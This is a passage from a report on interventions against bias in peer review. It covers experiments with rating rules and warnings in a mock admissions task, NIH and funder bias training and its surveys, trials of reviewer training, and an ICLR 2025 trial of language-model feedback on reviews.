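| Accept if above average overall | 73.7% | 1.62 | 0.01 | 63% | 16% |
| Practice with feedback | 69.2% | 1.11 | 0.08 | 70% | 32% |
| Write a rule from estimated averages | 67.4% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 66% | 31% |
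| Write a rule using one qualification | 65.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 66% | 36% |
| Two cut-offs, with leeway for near misses | 64.5% | 0.79 | 0.00 | 67% | 38% |

Roy and colleagues count the first four entries below the control group as the contest's successes. The "two out of three" entry and the above-average rule both greatly raised d′ and nearly closed the criterion gap. Practice with feedback raised d′ slightly and had no reliable effect on bias at this stage. Writing a rule from estimated averages reduced bias but did not change d′.

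In the above-average exercise, participants learned the average of each qualification, practised on eight applicants with feedback, and were then to accept people who were above average overall. They accepted only 39% of applicants, although the instructions asked for about half. They accepted weak applicants half as often as the control group did, but they also accepted fewer strong applicants (63% against 69%). A funder that used such a prompt would have a fairer and more accurate panel, but the panel would reject more of the good proposals.

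Both of these rules came with practice and feedback, but practice alone does not seem to explain their success. Pooled over three rounds, the effect sizes for sensitivity were 1.35 for the two-out-of-three rule, 1.04 for the above-average rule and 0.19 for the entry that consisted only of practice, on 32 applicants.

Raters who had to invent their own rules didn't invent good ones. One participant decided to accept applicants with one grade average above 3.5 and the other above 3.1, letters rated good or better, and an interview score above 77. Roy and colleagues calculated that this rule would give 67.2% accuracy, about what people manage with no rule. Another participant, asked to rely on a single qualification, chose to reject anyone with a science average below 3.3, which would give 54.6%, close to chance. The very simple rule of accepting everyone with an interview score of at least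 75 would give 71.9%, better than the control group.

A supplied rule can reduce accuracy if it is vague. One entry told participants to accept people with a science average above 3.5 and an interview score above 75, and also people "reasonably close" to these cut-offs if their humanities average was above 3.5. With sensible limits for "close", the rule would have given about 70% accuracy. Participants reached 64.5%, which was worse than people who had no rule, but the bias almost disappeared. Raters who are busy applying a rule, even a bad one, seem to pay less attention to the photograph.

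### Party loyalty and hiring experience

The 2019 studies found that a warning about one bias does not reduce another. In the third round of the contest, Roy and colleagues tested whether rules also affect only the bias they address. They recruited 2,006 American Democrats and Republicans and added a party logo to each application. In the control group, party mattered more than looks. The gap in criterion was 0.36 between applicants from the rater's own party and those from the other party, and 0.08 between attractive and unattractive applicants.

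The two-out-of-three rule cut the party gap to about 0.07 and the above-average rule cut it to about 0.05, though neither rule mentioned politics. With either rule, raters no longer showed a reliable preference for attractive applicants. Raters who wrote their own rule from estimated averages roughly halved the party gap but still favoured attractive applicants. Practice with feedback made no significant difference to either bias.

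Party loyalty is the bias in these experiments most similar to confirmation bias, because raters favour the side they already agree with. But these raters favoured people from their own party rather than evidence for their own view.

In the last round, 2,162 people with hiring experience did the original task. Their experience gave them no obvious protection, since the control group was about as accurate as the earlier ones and had a criterion gap of 0.10. The two best rules worked as well as before, with d′ at 1.84 and 1.69, compared with 0.96 in the control group. Writing a rule from estimated averages again reduced bias. Practice with feedback again raised d′, and this time also reduced bias slightly.

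The participants' hiring experience is uncertain because Roy and colleagues relied on self-reports. All participants had said beforehand that they had made hiring decisions, but about 18% of those who completed the study did not confirm this when asked again during it and were excluded.

### What the ban on mentioning looks leaves open

Whatever the contest shows about rules, it can't show that naming a bias doesn't work, because no entry was allowed to name the bias that Roy and colleagues measured. The seven messages were general warnings of the kind that had already failed in 2019. The message on automatic processes came closest to naming the bias. Participants saw pictures of an attractive and an unattractive group and read that people judge one group as more competent because of their faces, but they had to work out for themselves what distinguished the two groups.

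None of these studies directly compared the two-out-of-three rule with a plain request not to favour attractive people. The request in the 2019 studies reduced the named bias by an effect size of about 0.19, and the two best rules in the contest reduced bias by 0.23. These figures come from different samples and slightly different versions of the task, but they give no reason to think that a rule is much better than a specific warning at removing one known bias.

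The rules also raised accuracy greatly, which a warning doesn't do, and reduced a bias that nobody had mentioned. An organisation might do nearly as well with a warning if it knows exactly which bias it has and cares only about that one. If it doesn't know, or worries about mistakes in general, it would do better with a rule, provided it can find a good one.

All of these effects were also measured within minutes of participants reading the prompt, and the applicants were fictional. Reviewers may write a report weeks after reading a journal's instructions.

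### When nobody knows the formula

Finding a good rule was easy in the contest because the task had right answers. Entrants could look at the applications and work backwards to conditions that would pick out the strong applicants. The jump in accuracy therefore shows that people can apply a short set of rules derived from known answers, but not that criteria improve judgement when the person writing them is also guessing. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that all four successful entries depended in some way on the task having right answers, and they mention the problem of two equally glowing reference letters, one from a supervisor who praises everybody.

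Research has no answer key like the one in the admissions task. Reviewers disagree about how far novelty can make up for a small sample. If a journal told them to recommend any paper that met two of three conditions (an adequate sample, a plan registered in advance and an important question), they would probably agree more often, but they would not necessarily be right. They would consistently reject a brilliant exploratory study with twelve patients, because it would have neither an adequate sample nor a registered plan.

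There is a second difficulty, which I would put before the first for confirmation bias.

Raters in the mock task were given the grades, letters and interview scores and only had to combine them. A reviewer first has to decide whether the methods deserve a 2 or a 4, and Mahoney's reviewers went wrong at that step. A rule for combining scores can't correct a score that is already biased. Criteria might still help if they describe things a reviewer can check without much judgement, such as whether the authors report how they chose their sample size.

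The result for people who wrote a rule from estimated averages is more encouraging for research. Writing the rule did not make them more accurate, but it did reduce bias, and Roy and colleagues suggest that committing to a rule might be useful where the right answer is unknown. However, some self-made rules lowered accuracy while reducing bias. The experimenters could see this because they knew which applicants were strong. A journal would see the bias shrink but have no way to tell that its reviewers were making more mistakes.

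The contest offers no direct evidence on anchoring or concern about one's image, because participants saw no earlier scores and had no author or colleague to worry about. A rule might give a junior reviewer some protection when rejecting a senior colleague's paper, because the reviewer could cite the rule, but this is a guess.

### Predicting which prompts will work

Organisations usually choose prompts by intuition. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) reports a test of how good that intuition is. In three surveys, 902 non-experts read about the admissions task and its bias towards attractive applicants, then picked which of six interventions they thought would reduce the bias. In two experiments, 6,292 other people did the task after receiving one of the interventions or none.

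| Intervention | Share who expected it to work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your criteria and why they matter | 61–80% | No reliable effect |
| Make an if-then plan to ignore the face | 52–63% | Less bias |
| Read a short lesson on confirmation bias | 50–61% | No reliable effect |
| Expect researchers to check your decisions | 47–49% | No reliable effect |
| Wait four seconds before answering | 26–36% | Higher d′ |
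| Win a charity donation for high accuracy | 23–31% | No reliable effect |

Fewer than 1% of people picked exactly the two interventions that worked, compared with about 1.6% expected from random guessing. This comparison is a little unfair, because the survey asked about favouritism and the delay made people more accurate without changing their bias. Leaving the delay out, 5.8% of people were right about all five of the other interventions, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

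The if-then plan was the only one of the six that named the applicant's face as the source of the bias, which fits the 2019 finding that a prompt has to be specific. Writing down one's own criteria, the favourite, did no better than most of the self-made rules in the contest.

The lesson on confirmation bias was the only prompt in these experiments that concerned one of the three biases in reviewing, but the experimenters measured its effect on favouritism towards attractive people. The lesson explained confirmation bias in 236 words and suggested a way to counter it. Favouritism fell by an effect size of about 0.1 in each experiment. Neither drop was significant, though together they are weak evidence of a small benefit. The task didn't test whether the lesson made people fairer to evidence they disliked.

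The researchers who entered the contest had the same trouble. They knew the literature and had access to the applications, but only 4 of their 30 entries worked. Their most popular ideas, with seven entries each, were messages about bias and stories or pictures that reversed the stereotype, such as an attractive villain. None of these fourteen entries reliably reduced bias or raised d′ in both rounds.

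## Training and prompts given to working peer reviewers

Searches of the medical and preprint literature found no trial that gave working reviewers a prompt naming confirmation bias, anchoring or concern about one's image and compared their ratings with a control group's. The searches did not cover code review or the marking of students' work, so such a trial may exist in those fields.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals and found 22 (*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, 2016). The trials covered training, extra statistical reviewers, checklists, signed reviews, hidden author names and faster handling. These categories do not include warnings about bias.

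### What funders tell reviewers

Funders warn reviewers about bias. Health Research Alliance's *Types of Bias* (2024) illustrates confirmation bias with a committee chair who sums up a balanced discussion by listing the criticisms and barely mentioning the strengths. This is confirmation bias only if the chair already disliked the application. The example doesn't include that detail, and a chair in a hurry might give the same summary.

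Health Research Alliance's *Strategies to Mitigate Bias in Peer Review* advises reviewers to connect each score to specific information in the application, take frequent breaks, and ask themselves whether their comments are "similarly constructive / critical for all applicants". If a colleague raises something irrelevant during the discussion, reviewers can ask how it relates to the review criteria. Reviewers' checks of their own comments are probably weak against confirmation bias, because a reviewer who notices that they were harsher on one application can easily conclude that it had more faults.

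The handout also advises reviewing applications in random order. If a reviewer's score for one application pulls the next score towards it, and every panel member reads the applications alphabetically, then everyone's score for a given applicant is off in the same direction, because that applicant always follows the same strong or weak rival. When members read in different orders, their individual scores are still affected, but the errors partly cancel out in the average.

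In 2021 the Center for Scientific Review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created an online training module, which reviewers received four weeks before their panels met that autumn. According to the Center's *Reviewer Surveys* (2022), the module dealt mainly with favouritism towards famous scientists and institutions, not with any of the three biases this report covers. In it, applicants described bias they had met in reviews of their own work. Reviewers then did an exercise on loaded language and considered how to respond to a colleague's biased critique. Finally, they watched two versions of a mock panel discussing a flawed application from a renowned scientist, one in which biased remarks shaped the outcome and one in which reviewers challenged them.

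Some reviewers wanted the module to cover more. One wrote that most scientists think their own field's approach is the most rigorous and judge other approaches more harshly, a tendency close to confirmation bias.

Other comments show that concern about one's image can keep reviewers quiet about bias. One reviewer had rarely objected to it because colleagues might think they lacked expertise. Another feared that colleagues would retaliate when reviewing their grants. A third had pointed out a bias at a meeting, received a warning from a fellow reviewer in the men's bathroom, and lost their place at the next meeting. Training a whole panel might reduce this fear, because anyone who objects knows that the others have seen the same example. One reviewer welcomed the module partly for that reason.

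### Why satisfied trainees don't show fairer scores

The centre asked 10,382 reviewers to take the training. Of these, 6,312 completed it, and 3,166 of those answered an optional survey at the end. Among respondents, 91% thought the training had substantially improved their ability to identify bias.

Half of the trainees didn't answer, so the share of all trainees who agreed could be anywhere from 46%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 95%, if all of them did. The word "substantially" is also a bit strong, because the 91% seems to combine the about 60% of respondents who thought the training had helped to a large extent with the about 30% who thought it had helped to a moderate extent.

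The survey's main problem is that it didn't measure any scores, which a higher response rate would not have solved. Reviewers answered it as soon as they finished the module, before they had used what they learned. The survey had no control group, and nobody checked whether the reviewers could identify bias.

Reviewers can misjudge their own abilities. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) asked 75 public health professors how familiar they were with NIH's nine-point scoring scale. Those who had reviewed for funders, on an average of 19 panels, rated their familiarity at 4.5 out of 5, and novices rated theirs at 3.2. But the experienced reviewers were no more accurate than the novices at matching scores to their official descriptions.

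Reviewers who do become better at spotting bias may still spot it mainly in other people, as Pronin and colleagues' students did, or correct for it too little, as students did when Wilson and colleagues warned them about an anchor.

Health Research Alliance's *Pilot Test Evaluation* (2023) has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It evaluates a course with about half an hour of video, which funders' staff took in 2023. The share of staff who were very or extremely confident that they could identify bias rose from 21% before the course to 62% afterwards. Only 25 people finished. The pilot was meant to improve the course and try out the survey questions, so measuring confidence was reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the course works.

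The reviewers who answered the survey served on 389 panel meetings. If a random half of the panels had taken the training first, NIH could have checked, at little extra cost, whether the gap in scores between famous and little-known institutions was smaller on those panels. The comparison would have shown whether the training changed scores, though not which scores were right.

### The case for awareness

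*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* argues that reviewers' biases lead to biased publication outcomes and that awareness of bias can reduce it. It therefore recommends teaching reviewers about implicit bias and testing them for it, rather than assuming they learned about it elsewhere. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that NIH's study of its own reviewing also suggested training on implicit bias and on bias about lesser-known institutions.

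The argument has some merit, because reviewers can't correct a bias they have never heard of. In Axt's experiments on favouritism towards attractive people, making participants aware of the bias reduced it, but asking them to be fair did not. Trained panel members could also notice biased remarks that the speaker thinks are fair. The NIH module relied on this when it showed reviewers how to question a colleague.

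Having panel members question one another's comments should work better against reputation bias than against confirmation bias. They can hear when a colleague is praising an applicant's university instead of the proposal. But if a colleague calls a sample too small, the others can't tell whether that colleague would have said the same about a proposal they liked. Journal reviewers usually write their reports alone, so nobody is there to question them.

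*Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* is more sceptical. It accepts that bias-awareness training may help but argues that it will not fix racial gaps in funding, citing studies in which anti-bias training did not change biased behaviour. That dispute is about race, and neither side's evidence shows how awareness would affect reviewers who dislike a result.

### Trials of training

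Controlled trials have tested training in how to review, which has a broader aim than reducing bias. Bruce and colleagues combined the results of four trials with 616 reviewers. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers attended a workshop, received mentoring from a senior reviewer, or saw the ratings that editors had given their reports. At the BMJ, they attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package. Overall, training did not improve the quality of reviews.

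The meta-analysis found no benefit, but it doesn't rule one out, because the trials gave quite different results, the confidence interval was wide, and many reviewers dropped out. One trial of feedback from editors began with 150 reviewers and analysed 22.

The outcome is also a poor measure of fairness. Editors rated each report on qualities such as how well it discussed the methods and how constructive it was, and a biased report can score well on these. For example, Mahoney's reviewers caught the typing error more often when they disliked the results, so an editor might have rated those reports more highly.

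Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a more recent review, covers ten trials up to April 2022 and concludes that training may bring little or no improvement. The most encouraging result comes from a trial of 418 reviewers, evidently the one at the BMJ, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of 9 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that the self-taught package produced significant gains but the workshop did not, and that the gains didn't seem to last.

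Training at the BMJ also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Rejection was probably right for the manuscript they reviewed, in which the researchers had planted errors. But the trial included no sound manuscript for comparison, so it can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or harsher in general.

### Eleven minutes on how to use a scale

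Sattler and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing a prompt that names one of the three biases. They randomly assigned 75 professors to watch either an 11-minute video about scoring or no video. The video mentioned "anchoring bias", but used the term to mean bunching scores at one end of the scale. For example, a professor used to failing any student below 60% might give a poor proposal a score near the middle of NIH's scale, where it means "good". The video did not warn reviewers about the influence of scores they had already seen.

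Most of the video explained what each score means, so it was closer to a criteria prompt than to a warning. The professors then assigned scores to four descriptions taken word for word from NIH's guidance. For example, the correct score for a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses is 4, and for one with some strengths but at least one major weakness it is 7. (On this scale 1 is best.)

| | No video | Video |
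|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 35% | 74% |
| Agreement between raters (1 = perfect) | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Time spent reading the criteria | 4.2 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The gain in accuracy is large, and professors without the video scored the weaker descriptions too favourably. The gain in agreement is less certain, because each figure is based on only four descriptions. The confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.96 without the video and from 0.71 to 0.99 with it. Cochrane, apparently using the same trial, estimates the gain in agreement at 0.14 instead of 0.28, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.35, and rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

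The professors in the trial did not review proposals. They had to recall what each score meant just after hearing it, and Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that the results probably reflect a best case. Later accounts can make the trial sound more realistic than it was. For example, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that reviewers spent more time reviewing, but they spent the extra time reading the criteria.

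Confirmation bias can enter when a reviewer decides whether a weakness is major or minor. Suppose two reviewers read a study with 40 patients. One dislikes the result and calls the small sample a major weakness, while the other likes it and calls the sample a minor one. After watching the video, each would be more likely to pick the score that matches their description. Their scores would then reflect their opinions more accurately but would still be biased.

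### Prompts that changed the text

Reminders to check how well a manuscript is reported don't target bias, but they resemble bias prompts in form. Cochrane combined two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check items on reporting checklists. The share of items that the manuscripts reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 6). These short reminders therefore made little or no difference, even though they named specific things to check.

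In *The good, bad, and ugly of comment prompts*, Mu and Schunn (2025) analysed 2,883 prompts that teachers in 281 university courses wrote for students reviewing one another's work online. The study was not an experiment, so a teacher who wrote good prompts may also have run a better course.

Prompts that listed specific aspects of the assignment to comment on were associated with longer comments, which the student authors also found more helpful. When teachers asked for elaboration, comments were longer but less helpful, and when they asked for examples, comments were shorter but more helpful. Mu and Schunn left out prompts that asked for ratings, so the study doesn't show how prompts affect scores. Helpfulness is also a doubtful measure of fairness, because the authors' ratings gave reviewers a grading incentive to write what authors wanted to hear.

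*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* reports the largest randomised trial, which measured both the text and the scores of reviews. At ICLR 2025, half of about 45,000 reviews were randomly chosen to receive feedback from a system of five language models. The system read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received private suggestions and could ignore them.

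| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer revised the text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Reviewer changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewer changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% covers only reviews for which the system sent suggestions, and the acceptance figures compare papers that had at least one review chosen for feedback with papers that had none. The feedback clearly changed the text of the reviews. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, though the reviewers in these cases had adopted most of the suggestions. Scores changed little, and neither the average change nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups.

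These results don't rule out that feedback could make scores fairer, because the system didn't check for bias. The average score would also be a poor measure of whether a prompt reduces confirmation bias, because corrections by reviewers with opposite views could cancel out.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78% had considered revising their reviews and 57% had revised them. The 57% is about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey volunteers were probably keener than most. Reviewers who described their edits had mostly added explanations, clarified wording or made suggestions more concrete. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions".

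Many of the others thought that the feedback was generic or that their reviews were already good enough. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. One interviewee complained that the system criticized his draft after he had finished it, and expected senior reviewers to resent this even more. Reviewers would probably resist a prompt suggesting that they were biased more than one asking for a clearer sentence. Tetlock and colleagues found that people tend to defend positions they have already taken, so a prompt about bias would also be badly timed if it arrived after the review.
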